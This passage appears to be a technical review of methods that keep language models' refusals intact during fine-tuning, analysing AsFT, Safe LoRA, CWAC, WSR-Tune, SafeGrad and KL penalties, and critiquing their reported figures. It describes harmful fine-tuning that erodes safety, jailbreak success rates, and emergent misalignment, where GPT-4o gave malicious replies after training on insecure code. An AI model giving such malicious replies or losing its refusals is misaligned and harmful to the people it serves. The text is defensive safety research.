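Safety neurons also differ between languages. Zhao and colleagues compared English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese and found that the overlap was typically below 30%. *Who Transfers Safety?* reports that strengthening the small group of neurons shared between well-resourced languages and others makes refusals more consistent across languages. These findings are compatible, since a small overlap can still have a large effect. But a penalty based on importances measured on English requests may not protect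 refusals in Thai.

Other work from 2026 also builds on localisation. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* assumes that a sparse set of feed-forward neurons can influence safety. *NeST* finds safety neurons in an original model, then repairs models that others have fine-tuned from it by training only the neurons in the same positions on safety data. This kind of repair is weaker evidence for a penalty than it first appears, because the trained neurons only have to push the model back towards refusing, which they can do even if fine-tuning did its damage elsewhere.

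Published results on freezing conflict. Li and colleagues report in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* that freezing their chosen layers during fine-tuning preserved safety and kept task performance. Wei and colleagues found the opposite when they froze single weights. This might be because they froze weights scattered through the model, which left others in every layer free to change, while freezing whole layers keeps a stretch of the computation intact. The training runs may also have differed in how far they moved the model. Freezing the same number of other layers, under the same training settings, would show whether the benefit comes from those particular layers or from changing less of the model.

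## Penalising only some directions of weight change

Freezing and elastic weight consolidation (EWC) treat each weight separately, so they resist changes to several weights even when the effects would cancel out and leave refusals intact. A penalty on combinations of weights could allow these changes and resist only the harmful ones.

To do this for a whole model, a developer picks a set of directions in weight space and penalises only the part of the change that lies along them:

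L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · ‖P(θ − θ0)‖²

P is a projection, a matrix that keeps the part of a vector inside a chosen subspace (all combinations of the chosen directions) and removes the rest. If the subspace is the whole space, the penalty is the same as L2-SP.

Researchers disagree about which directions to restrain. Most methods restrain movement in directions that refusals seem to depend on. A method called AsFT instead leaves the model free to move along the direction that alignment training took and restrains it in all others.

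### The alignment direction

Companies that release a chat model often release its unaligned base model too. For each weight matrix, the alignment direction is the difference between the two:

d = W_aligned − W_unaligned

*AsFT*, published at the AAAI conference in 2026, splits the fine-tuning update ΔW into a part along d and a part orthogonal to it (at right angles), and penalises the orthogonal part:

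C = d(dᵀd)⁻¹dᵀ

L = L_task + λ · ‖(I − C)ΔW‖²

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves everything unchanged. The method needs no safety data, only the two sets of released weights.

The weights of Llama-2, Qwen-2 and Gemma-2 could move about 13, 44 and 67 times as far along d before safety failed as along a direction found by training on harmful examples. This supports penalising movement in the harmful direction, but a developer can't know that direction in advance, so AsFT penalises all movement orthogonal to d instead.

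This is a very rough proxy, because nearly every random direction is orthogonal to d, and the original safety basin was flat for some distance in random directions. The penalty as defined also exempts movement both ways along d, including along −d, which takes the model back towards its unaligned version.

Safe LoRA, an earlier method, uses the same direction after training instead of during it. For each layer, it multiplies the LoRA update by Ĉ = ddᵀ/‖d‖, a rough substitute for C. If the result differs in direction from the original update by more than a set threshold, Safe LoRA uses the result in place of the update. Otherwise, it keeps the original update. Because this happens after training, a developer can try several thresholds without retraining. *AsFT* argues that correcting only some layers can disrupt features that neighbouring layers share, whereas a penalty lets all the layers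 adjust together.

### AsFT on harmless data

The main AsFT experiments fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful by default. The base task was AG News, in which the model sorts news stories by topic. One set of runs used only harmless examples. The harmful score is an attack success rate (ASR) judged by a safety classifier. SafeInstr is a form of replay.

| Method | Harmful score, harmless data | Accuracy, harmless data | Harmful score, 10% harmful data | Accuracy, 10% harmful data |
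|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 2.4% | 82.9% | 17.6% | 84.3% |
| SafeInstr | 1.6% | 83.9% | 16.8% | 84.3% |
| Safe LoRA | 2.4% | 82.9% | 5.6% | 81.2% |
| AsFT | 1.6% | 83.0% | 4.0% | 84.3% |

On harmless data, AsFT lowered the harmful score by 0.8 points compared with standard fine-tuning. Most of the paper's scores are multiples of 0.4, which suggests that the test used about 250 requests and that the 0.8-point drop reflects two replies. *AsFT* reports an average improvement of 17.44 points over standard fine-tuning across five data mixtures. Nearly all of that improvement comes from the mixtures that include harmful examples, since the harmless run contributes only 0.16 points.

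Fine-tuning on AG News did almost no damage for AsFT to prevent, so this result doesn't show that AsFT fails on harmless data. Safe LoRA's scores on harmless data exactly match those of standard fine-tuning, which suggests that its correction changed little or nothing.

### What the reported angles establish

*AsFT* supports its choice of direction with cosines, which are 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for orthogonal ones. The average cosine between d and the updates from harmful training was 0.00063, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. The paper concludes that harmful updates are unusually orthogonal to d, and that d therefore encodes safety.

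In a space with N dimensions, however, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 1/√N. This is 0.00024 for a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and about 0.00001 for all 6.7 billion weights of Llama-2-7B. A harmful update with a cosine of 0.00063 is, if anything, slightly less orthogonal to d than a random update would be.

The cosine for random directions is about 35 times too large for one matrix and 700 times too large for the whole model. It also stays between 0.00848 and 0.00849 in all six rows of the table, whereas true random cosines would scatter around zero. The two figures may come from different calculations. For example, one might average absolute values over many short pieces of the weights, while the other lets positive and negative values cancel.

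Even a correct comparison with random directions would leave out the important comparison, between harmful and harmless updates. *AsFT* describes training on harmless data to obtain harmless update directions, but the table gives cosines only for harmful and random ones. If harmless updates are just as orthogonal to d, as the geometry would lead us to expect, the penalty can't separate them from harmful ones.

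### What the penalty amounts to

The formula for C gives very different penalties depending on how one reads d. If d is a single long vector, C keeps one direction out of millions. For an update whose cosine with d is c, the penalty is

λ · (1 − c²) · ‖ΔW‖²

With c = 0.0085, the factor 1 − c² is 0.99993. This is a plain L2 penalty for all practical purposes.

If d is a square matrix of full rank, meaning that no row is a combination of the others, then d has an inverse and

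C = d · d⁻¹ · (dᵀ)⁻¹ · dᵀ = I

The difference between two trained models, d, almost certainly has full rank, so I − C is zero and the penalty vanishes for every update. *AsFT* measured an effective rank of about 700 out of 4,000, but effective rank describes how concentrated the change is, while the formula includes every direction, however small the change in it. The penalty would remain nonzero only on matrices with more rows than columns, where d can't span the whole space.

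The experiments seem to have used neither version. The published paper gives only the exact formula, but the first version of *AsFT*, from 2025, says it replaces C with Safe LoRA's Ĉ = ddᵀ/‖d‖ to save computation. Ĉ isn't a projection, which would multiply each direction by 0 or 1. For a square matrix, the average multiplier of Ĉ equals the typical size of an entry in d.

Suppose alignment typically changed each weight by 0.001. The average multiplier would then be 0.001. If the whole change were spread evenly over 700 of 4,096 directions, the multiplier in those directions would be only 0.006. The penalty would be about 1% weaker than plain L2 in those directions and identical to it in the others. It could differ more in a few dominant directions, but AsFT would mostly act as a plain L2 penalty.

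This would also explain an experiment that *AsFT* offers as evidence for its choice of direction. Penalising the part of the update along d, instead of the orthogonal part, did not reduce the harmful score at any strength. With a multiplier of 0.006, that alternative penalty is almost 30,000 times weaker than L2, so it would have no effect regardless of what d represents. A run with a plain L2 penalty at the same λ would settle whether this explanation is right, but the paper's baselines do not include one.

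In Safe LoRA, the same small multiplier means that "projecting" a layer nearly erases its update, so the method would work mainly by resetting selected layers to their aligned weights.

### Two further tests of AsFT

If AsFT is close to an L2 penalty, it should improve safety but hold back learning. Two later groups mostly found this when they compared AsFT with their own methods on harmless maths data. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, trained all the weights on 5,000 examples. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, averaged the ASR over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to trick a model into complying). The table shows GSM8K results, with standard fine-tuning before the arrow and AsFT after it.

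| Study | Model | ASR | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 52.2% → 20.3% | 70.8% → 57.4% |
| Peng and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 66.7% → 23.8% | 75.9% → 40.4% |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 20.8% → 5.3% | 41.2% → 19.7% |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 10.0% → 0.9% | 45.9% → 28.4% |
| Kim and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B-IT | 5.4% → 4.8% | 69.8% → 36.6% |
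| Kim and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.6% → 3.7% | 67.3% → 71.6% |

On harmless data, the penalty does help where standard fine-tuning does much damage, but it usually prevents a large part of the maths learning. A smaller λ might have balanced the two better. The absolute accuracies in the first study should also be treated with caution, since 70.8% is far above what other researchers obtained when they trained the same Llama-2 model on GSM8K.

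### Does alignment have a subspace of its own?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the assumption behind AsFT and Safe LoRA on five Llama and Qwen models. They found the directions in which each aligned model's weights differed most from its base model's. They then fine-tuned the aligned models and kept only the part of the update inside the subspace those directions span. As a control, they did the same with random subspaces of equal size.

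If movement along the alignment directions were safe, this filtered update should do less harm than a randomly filtered one. In one experiment they trained on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples. GPT-4o-mini scored replies to harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5. These are the results when the subspace covered half of all directions:

| Model | Measure | Aligned | Random half kept | Alignment half kept | Whole update |
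|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Maths accuracy | 47% | 52% | 55% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Harmfulness | 1.55 | 1.68 | 1.80 | 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Maths accuracy | 61% | 64% | 65% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmfulness | 1.47 | 1.57 | 1.69 | 1.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths accuracy | 74% | 75% | 75% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmfulness | 1.30 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.96 |

Updates along the alignment directions were more harmful than random ones in all three models. The gaps are small, but AsFT relies on the opposite being true. Maths accuracy was also as high as with random directions, or higher. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that a given amount of change along the alignment directions simply affects behaviour more, whether for better or worse. These directions also contained no larger share of the update than random ones did, whether the training data were harmful or useful.

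Removing the alignment directions from an update did not work either. It reduced harmfulness about as fast as removing random directions did, and it reduced maths accuracy faster.

They then tested whether some other subspace might be specific to safety. If so, alignment training and harmful training should change it in opposite ways, and the largest directions of their weight updates should overlap strongly. All the updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but the strongest overlap was between harmful training and maths training. When they replaced the released aligned models with ones they had trained only on safe replies, the strongest overlap was between safety training and maths training. This agrees with the finding that safety regions share many weights with the regions used for general ability.

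The results are strong evidence against subspaces built from the largest weight changes, but weaker evidence against safety subspaces in general. A direction can matter greatly for refusals even if training did not move the weights far along it, so directions chosen by their effect on refusals might behave differently.

The paper's measurements also don't fully support its conclusion about activations. Harmful and harmless prompts produced activations with overlapping main directions, but two groups of points can lie in the same plane and still be separable by a line. Cao and colleagues trained linear probes that did separate the harmful prompts' activations from the harmless ones'.

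### Drift toward danger

Another approach is to identify harmful directions and penalise movement along only those. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* that harmless training moves a model along them. They trained a model separately on two harmful datasets and took each resulting weight change as a danger direction. They then obtained a safety direction by training the same starting model to prefer safe replies. Adding more of a danger direction to the weights steadily reduced safety, and adding more of the safety direction increased it.

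Next, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples and measured the accumulated weight change along each direction. It grew throughout training along both danger directions but stayed near zero along the safety direction. A reward model scored the safety of the replies. Early on, the change along the danger directions grew quickly to about 6, but the safety score fell only from 5 to 4. The change then grew more slowly, yet the score dropped below 1, as one would expect if the model had crossed the edge of a safety basin.

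This suggests adding a term such as λ · (u · Δθ)², where u is a danger direction of length 1. Wang and colleagues instead used the directions to score individual training examples by risk. *AsFT* tested a related penalty on identified harmful directions, for developers who have harmful data but no base model. With 10% harmful training data, the penalty reduced the average harmful score from 14.8% to 9.0%, compared with 3.2% for the main method, which restrains almost all directions.

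The danger directions may not be specific to danger. Harmful training and Dolly training both teach a model to answer instructions directly, which could account for much of the movement along these directions. The overlap Ponkshe and colleagues found between harmful and maths updates makes this more plausible. Measuring the drift along a direction obtained from a different harmless dataset would show how much of the movement is general. If most of it is general, penalising the danger direction will also slow ordinary learning.

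### Protecting the directions that refusals use

*SafeAnchor* selects directions by their Fisher information for safety and keeps fine-tuning updates orthogonal to them. It also monitors safety as training moves from one domain to the next. After three domains, the model kept 93% of its original safety score. Raising the protection setting from 0.80 to 0.95 improved safety by 3.1 points and lowered task performance by 2.2. With only 100 safety examples, the final score was 83.1 instead of 85.2. A long enough series of domains could use up the directions that remain free, although the experiments showed no sign of this after five.

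*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that staying orthogonal is harder than it sounds. An update may start out orthogonal to the directions that safety depends on, but the curvature of the task loss then bends its path towards them. Suppose the resulting acceleration is a. After training time t, the model has moved ½at² in a sensitive direction, and if the safety loss there has curvature k, it has risen by

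½ · k · (½at²)² = k · a² · t⁴/8

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. This is a serious problem for a method that checks the direction only at the start. It is less serious for a penalty on accumulated change or a projection applied at every step, because both resist movement into a protected direction whatever caused it.

Both still depend on the protected directions remaining the ones that matter for safety. Guo and colleagues found that alignment makes safety behaviour less sensitive to weight changes overall, and that harmless fine-tuning then concentrates the sensitivity in the late feed-forward layers. A subspace measured once on the aligned model could therefore miss directions that become important later.

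### Coupling weights and activations

Peng and colleagues' method, Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints (CWAC), derives its protected directions from the inputs that a layer receives. Let X hold those inputs for harmful prompts that the aligned model refuses. If an update satisfies

ΔW · X = 0

then (W + ΔW)X = WX, and the layer's output for those inputs is unchanged. CWAC finds the input directions that harmful prompts hardly use and allows updates to affect only those. It applies this to one matrix per feed-forward block, in the middle layers.

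The printed algorithm projects the gradient, but the experiments used AdamW, which then rescales each entry and can move the update outside the allowed subspace. Projecting the update after this rescaling would avoid the problem.

CWAC also penalises changes in 100 internal features linked to refusal. It finds them with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents activations using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Training the autoencoder took 6.5 hours on one GPU, and fine-tuning took less than 10% longer than usual.

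Peng and colleagues argue that neither constraint is enough alone. If h is the input to a layer, its output before the nonlinear step changes by approximately

W0 · Δh + ΔW · h0

Holding the weights fixed leaves the first term, and holding the activations fixed leaves the second. But for a given prompt, a layer's input changes only if the weights in earlier layers have changed, so a penalty that keeps every matrix close to its original value must also keep Δh small. The argument against constraining weights alone does apply when the constraint covers only some layers or directions, as CWAC's own weight constraint does. The case against constraining activations alone is sounder, because preserving activations on one set of harmful prompts doesn't guarantee that they will be preserved on others.

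The experiments give partial support. The figures below are ASRs averaged over three harmless tasks, recalculated from the task scores because two of the published averages do not match those scores.

| Model | Standard fine-tuning | Weights only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 50.2% | 14.5% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 52.2% | 17.1% | 19.7% | 10.9% |
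| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 64.8% | 19.2% | 31.9% | 23.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 48.7% | 17.0% | 20.0% | 10.1% |

The weight constraint alone achieved most of the reduction, and on Mistral it was safer than the combination. However, adding the activation penalty improved average task accuracy by 4 to 5 points in all four models.

### Changing the coordinates before freezing

Kim, Won and colleagues start from the same kind of input data but use it to rewrite the weights. Their method, WSR-Tune, finds the main directions U of a layer's inputs on harmful prompts and refusals, and replaces the matrix W with

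W̃ = W · U

This loses no information, because multiplying by Uᵀ recovers W. Each entry of W̃ controls the response to one input direction instead of one input number. WSR-Tune scores each entry by the size of the safety loss's gradient, freezes the top 10% in each layer, and trains the rest. Unlike SNIP's score, this one isn't multiplied by the weight's current size, so small weights can still score highly.

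In a Llama-2-7B model that Kim and colleagues used for a freezing test, the ASR was 53.8% with nothing frozen, 34.0% with 10% of the original weights frozen, and 18.4% with half of them frozen. Freezing 10% after the change of coordinates gave 14.7%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on GSM8K, the new coordinates made much less difference:

| Method | ASR | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 20.8% | 41.2% |
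| Freezing in the original coordinates | 9.2% | 40.4% |
| WSR-Tune | 6.9% | 39.0% |

Freezing in the original coordinates accounts for 11.6 points of the 13.9-point fall in ASR. Changing the coordinates lowers the ASR by another 2.3 points but also lowers accuracy by 1.4 points. WSR-Tune still did well on other models. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, for example, it cut the ASR from 10.0% to 1.4% and raised maths accuracy from 45.9% to 49.6%, whereas AsFT lowered accuracy to 28.4%.

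It is less clear that protecting particular directions produced these gains. Freezing only 1% of the entries gave an ASR of 6.8% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, almost the same as freezing 10%. Either freezing a tiny share of the entries provides nearly all the benefit, or some of the benefit comes from another part of the procedure. The learning rate could contribute, because Kim and colleagues chose it separately for each method. The change of coordinates could also contribute, because an optimiser like Adam, which scales each coordinate separately, takes different steps in the new coordinates even if nothing is frozen. A run that changes the coordinates and keeps the same learning rate but freezes nothing would show how much of the gain comes from freezing.

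## Penalising change in the model's outputs and activations

A penalty on outputs measures how far apart the next-token probabilities of the aligned model and the model in training are when both are given the same text. Unlike penalties on weights, it doesn't require a guess about which weights or directions matter for refusals. The weights can change freely as long as the predictions on that text stay the same.

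### KL divergence in both directions

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q over the same tokens,

KL(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i · log(p_i/q_i)

The KL divergence between distributions p and q is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Swapping p and q changes the result, so a developer has to choose a direction.

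Suppose the aligned model refuses a request with probability 0.98 and the fine-tuned model refuses it with probability 0.60. If refusing and complying are the only two outcomes, then

KL(aligned‖new) = 0.98 · log(0.98/0.60) + 0.02 · log(0.02/0.40) = 0.42 nats

KL(new‖aligned) = 0.60 · log(0.60/0.98) + 0.40 · log(0.40/0.02) = 0.90 nats

KL(aligned‖new) averages over the aligned model's outputs, so most of the penalty comes from refusals that have become less likely. Reversing the divergence to KL(new‖aligned) averages over the new model's outputs instead, so most of the penalty comes from compliant responses to which the aligned model assigned very low probability.

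| New probability of refusing | KL(aligned‖new) | KL(new‖aligned) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 2.16 | 3.20 |
| 0.01 | 4.42 | 3.82 |

In this example KL(new‖aligned) can't exceed log(1/0.02), or 3.9 nats, while KL(aligned‖new) grows without limit as the refusal disappears.

For a small weight change Δ, both directions of the KL divergence are approximately ½ · ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix for the prompts used to measure the penalty. Close to the aligned model, a KL penalty is therefore equivalent to elastic weight consolidation (EWC) with the full matrix instead of its diagonal, but without storing that matrix. Farther away, the KL penalty is more accurate than EWC because it doesn't rely on the quadratic approximation that makes EWC underestimate the loss of a firm refusal.

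The penalty requires an extra forward pass through the aligned model for each batch. Under LoRA this needs no second copy of the weights, because the program can switch off the update BA and run the same text again. The program still has to hold two full sets of next-token probabilities in memory, one from each model. With Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, each set takes roughly 128 MB for a 500-token example at 2 bytes per number.

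### The best prediction for a single token

Consider one position in a training answer. Let t be the target distribution, which puts probability 1 on the token in the data, let a be the aligned model's distribution, and let p be the prediction we are free to choose. The penalised loss at this position is

−Σ_i t_i · log p_i + λ · Σ_i a_i · log(a_i/p_i)

The term Σ a_i · log a_i doesn't depend on p. Dropping it leaves

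−Σ_i (t_i + λ · a_i) · log p_i

This is an ordinary cross-entropy loss with t + λa in place of the target. Those weights add up to 1 + λ, and the minimum subject to Σ p_i = 1 is

p = (t + λ · a)/(1 + λ)

The best prediction is a weighted average of the training answer and the aligned model's own prediction. If the aligned model gave the correct token almost no probability, the new model should give it 0.91 at λ = 0.1, 0.50 at λ = 1 and 0.25 at λ = 3. Below λ = 1, the training answer is always the most probable token. If the aligned model already gave the correct token a probability of 0.9, the optimum at λ = 0.1 is 0.99, so the penalty has little effect where the aligned model already favours the training answer.

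A small chance of error on each token compounds over an answer. If three tokens contradict the aligned model and each has a 0.91 probability of being sampled correctly, the probability of getting all three right is 0.91³, or about 75%. With ten such tokens, it is about 39%. Always choosing the most probable token avoids these sampling errors.

The formula assumes that the penalty is KL(aligned‖new), that the task loss and the penalty are averaged over tokens in the same way, and that the network can fit each position separately.

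### Task prompts or safety prompts

A KL penalty computed on the user's own maths problems only indirectly limits change in how the model responds to harmful requests. The developer is assuming that refusals and maths answers depend on the weights in similar ways.

*CRAFT* (2026), a method for training one model on a series of tasks, makes this dependence explicit. It bounds forgetting on an old task by the KL divergence on that task's prompts, but its penalty uses the new task's prompts. Only a factor comparing how sensitive the old and new outputs are to the update links the two. If refusals are much more sensitive than maths answers, a small KL divergence on maths prompts only weakly limits how much the model forgets about refusing.

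The two-weight example suggests how much the choice of prompts could matter. If we treat the curvature of each loss as its Fisher information, a KL penalty on task prompts behaves like the equal penalty, while one on safety prompts behaves like EWC with the correct importances, which left about an eighth of the safety loss.

Another advantage of safety prompts is that the task data contain no competing answers to them, so the best prediction on a safety prompt is the aligned model's own, whatever the value of λ. The penalty on these prompts can conflict with the task only because both depend on the same weights.

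Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, use this kind of penalty. They compute KL(aligned‖new) on 100 safety examples, with a strength of 1. They argue that the aligned model's whole distribution is a richer signal than a written refusal, which identifies only one correct token at each position. The method also adjusts the task gradient. If g is the task gradient, s is the gradient of the safety term and g · s is negative, so that a step on the task would worsen safety, the method replaces g with

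g − [(g · s)/‖s‖²] · s

which removes the conflicting part.

Yi and colleagues report an average cosine between the two gradients of 0.02 on harmless data, falling to −0.16 when all the data are harmful. The projection would therefore change little in benign fine-tuning. But the algebra of the KL penalty suggests that its gradient should tend to oppose the task gradient even then. Near θ0 the penalty's gradient is F(θ − θ0), and after one plain step of size γ along the task gradient g, θ − θ0 equals −γg. If the task gradient has hardly changed, its inner product with the safety gradient is −γ · gᵀFg, which is never positive. The reported cosine may therefore have been measured with the ordinary loss on written refusals, which the paper defines before it introduces KL.

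The main comparison uses training data that contain harmful examples. When these made up 5% of a sentiment-classification dataset, standard fine-tuning of Gemma-3-4B-IT gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 34.9%. SafeGrad lowered it to 3.3% and simple replay to 3.1%. SafeGrad's advantage appeared as the harmful share grew. At 25%, its ASR was 4.2%, compared with 37.5% for replay. In the 5% mixture, which is the closest to benign fine-tuning, SafeGrad's KL term and projection brought no visible gain over mixing in refusals.

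### KL against emergent misalignment

The most detailed test of a KL penalty on task prompts concerns a different failure, emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that a model acquires from training on a narrow set of bad examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues discovered it in GPT-4o, which gave malicious replies to unrelated prompts after training on deliberately insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats it as related to weakened refusals but distinct from them, because it changes much more than the model's willingness to answer harmful requests.

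Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on four datasets of subtly bad answers: insecure code and poor legal, medical and security advice. Each run used 5,400 examples. They then asked the model 24 open-ended questions outside those fields, and GPT-4o-mini scored every reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. They also measured how often the model gave bad answers within the field it was trained on, to see how well it had learned the task.

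Besides a KL penalty with λ = 0.1, the table includes LDIFS, a penalty on activations, with λ = 1.

| Training data | Broad misalignment: standard | KL | LDIFS | Bad answers in the field: standard | KL | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 51.6% | 25.7% | 53.0% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 26.8% | 22.7% | 8.7% | 22.0% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 20.2% | 51.7% | 35.8% | 51.3% |
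| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 24.4% | 16.8% | 6.6% | 17.7% |

The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the broad misalignment on every dataset. It also made the replies more coherent, cutting the share of incoherent ones from 22.7% to 2.3% after legal training, so the lower misalignment score isn't the result of more replies being too garbled to count. With the 32-billion-parameter version of the model, the penalty cut broad misalignment from 40.8% to 5.8% after legal training and from 35.4% to 2.5% after medical training.

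Every figure comes from a single run. A second run of the legal setting, in the paper's search over λ, gave 3.0% instead of 2.2%, a difference far too small to change the conclusion.

These runs computed KL only on the training examples, yet the benefit extended to questions on other subjects, so an indirect constraint can evidently work. The problem was easier to limit here than in benign fine-tuning, though, because the penalty acted directly on the bad answers that caused it. Benign data, such as solutions to maths problems, contains no comparable answers for the penalty to act on.

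Part of the benefit may come from the model learning less. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that broad misalignment mostly rises as the training loss falls, and that none of the learning-rate schedules they tried gave clearly better alignment at the same loss. The KL penalty did seem to change that relationship, at least for code. At λ = 0.03, broad misalignment after code training fell from 4.0% to 0.5%, while bad answers within the field stayed at 50.2%. On the legal data, the same setting lowered broad misalignment only to 18.4%, and stronger penalties reduced both measures together.

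When Kaczér and colleagues also trained the model on good answers to the same kinds of question, broad misalignment was between 0% and 1.3%, compared with 0.1% before training. They did not add a KL penalty to those runs, which had little misalignment to prevent. Zhang and colleagues also saw some broad misalignment after training on harmless data, in their case the most upvoted human answers to chemistry questions, though less than after training on the most downvoted ones.

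### The task the model could not learn

To see whether the defences block useful learning, Kaczér and colleagues wrote an arithmetic task with redefined operators. In one version, "+" means multiply and "×" means add, so 4 + 2 is 8. They also trained the model to answer questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The scores are the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

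| Task | Before training | Standard fine-tuning | KL, λ = 0.1 | LDIFS, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arithmetic | 40.8% | 37.0% | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| + and × swapped | 0% | 30.0% | 0% | 29.4% |
| + and × swapped, − and ÷ swapped | 1.0% | 34.3% | 1.0% | 34.9% |
| All four operators rotated | 0% | 37.7% | 0% | 37.7% |
| Faroese questions | 0% | 41.6% | 44.6% | 39.5% |

With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing about the new operators. These are single runs too, but chance is unlikely to explain three failures that each match the untrained score exactly.

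The mixture formula predicts a very different result. At λ = 0.1, the new answer should still get a probability of 0.91, even if the aligned model gave it zero probability. On a problem with three redefined steps, the model should keep about 75% of the accuracy of standard fine-tuning with sampling, and all of it with greedy decoding. The actual training must differ somehow from the formula's assumptions, and the paper's definition of the loss doesn't specify the direction of KL or how token positions are treated.

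The simplest explanation is that the penalty is summed over tokens. If the code averages the task loss over the tokens of a reply but sums the KL, a 30-token reply turns λ = 0.1 into an effective strength of 3. The optimum then gives the new answer a probability of 0.25 and the old one 0.75, and three redefined steps in a row succeed less than 2% of the time. This mistake is easy to make, for instance with PyTorch's "batchmean" setting for KL, which divides by the first dimension of the data, usually the number of examples rather than tokens.

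The search over λ fits this explanation. At λ = 0.3, the formula still assigns a probability of at least 0.77 to the token in the training data, yet the share of bad legal answers fell from 22.7% to 0.6%. However, a long reply offers many chances to return to the aligned model's phrasing, so the drop is only suggestive evidence.

The direction of KL could matter as well. If the penalty is KL(new‖aligned), and the aligned model gave the correct token a probability a, the optimum p satisfies

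λ · [log(p/(1 − p)) − log(a/(1 − a))] = 1/p

At λ = 0.1, this direction is more permissive for mildly unlikely tokens, with p = 0.996 when a = 0.01. It is much stricter for tokens that the aligned model gives almost no probability, with p falling to 0.69 when a is one in a million and to 0.44 when a is one in ten billion. The old answer stays more probable when a is below about two in a billion. This could cause the whole failure only if the aligned model gave 6 an extraordinarily high probability as the answer to 4 + 2.

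Slow training is a less convincing explanation. With KL(aligned‖new) averaged over tokens, the gradient with respect to the model's raw scores is (1 + λ) times the gap between the current prediction and the mixture, so the pull towards the new answer is about as strong as in standard fine-tuning. But the runs lasted only about 340 steps, and standard fine-tuning had reached just 30% to 38% by the end. If a model learns the new rules suddenly and late, even a short delay could leave it at zero. Kaczér and colleagues varied λ only on the misalignment datasets. One run on the operators with λ = 0.01 and a longer one with λ = 0.1 would do much to distinguish between these explanations.

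The Faroese result shows that a task can be new to a model without contradicting what it has already learned. The answers are copied from the text in the prompt, and the aligned model probably already gave many of the right tokens a fair probability, even though it never produced an exact match. Standard fine-tuning averaged 40.7% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.7, so the 44.6% reached with the KL penalty looks like a real improvement, perhaps because the penalty reduced overfitting. Most commercial fine-tuning is probably closer to the Faroese task than to redefined arithmetic. But a company that trains a model on its own unusual conventions, such as codes that reuse ordinary words, could run into the same problem as the redefined arithmetic.

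Kaczér and colleagues also tested the penalty in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own answers and a reward replaces the training text. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 66.3% on school maths problems before training. After training, it scored 90.7% without a penalty, 87.7% with a penalty strength of 0.1, 78.3% at 0.3 and 61.3% at 1.0, which is lower than before training. These are averages of three runs.

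Their preferred defence was a form of replay that added 5% ordinary instruction-following examples, chosen because misaligned models gave the answers a much lower probability than the aligned model did. This lowered broad misalignment after legal training to 0.8%, and the model still learned the legal data almost as well. It also did not hinder learning of the operator task.

### When the penalty ends

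A penalty constrains the model only while it is part of the training loss. Soligo and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Kaczér and colleagues, found that KL regularisation suppressed emergent misalignment, but that the misalignment returned after minimal further training without the penalty. They explain that emergent misalignment arises because behaving badly in general takes a smaller weight change than behaving badly on one task, and is more stable. On this account, the KL penalty keeps the model from reaching the general solution, but that solution remains a small weight change away.

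However, evidence about how quickly models become misaligned and recover is fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first found that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but the effect largely disappeared when the good and bad replies were of similar length.

In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) reduced the penalty during training. Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait, such as a fondness for eagles, from one model to another through training text that seems unrelated to it, such as number sequences. Their method, liminal training, applies KL(aligned‖new) at λ = 1 for the first of three passes over the data, then lowers λ steadily to zero. It sums the KL over the tokens of the reply and softens both distributions with a temperature of 2, which gives less likely tokens more influence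 on the penalty.

In one experiment, a teacher model solved maths problems in French, and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained on the solutions. The aim was for Qwen to learn the maths while still answering English questions in English. The share of French replies is an average over all of training.

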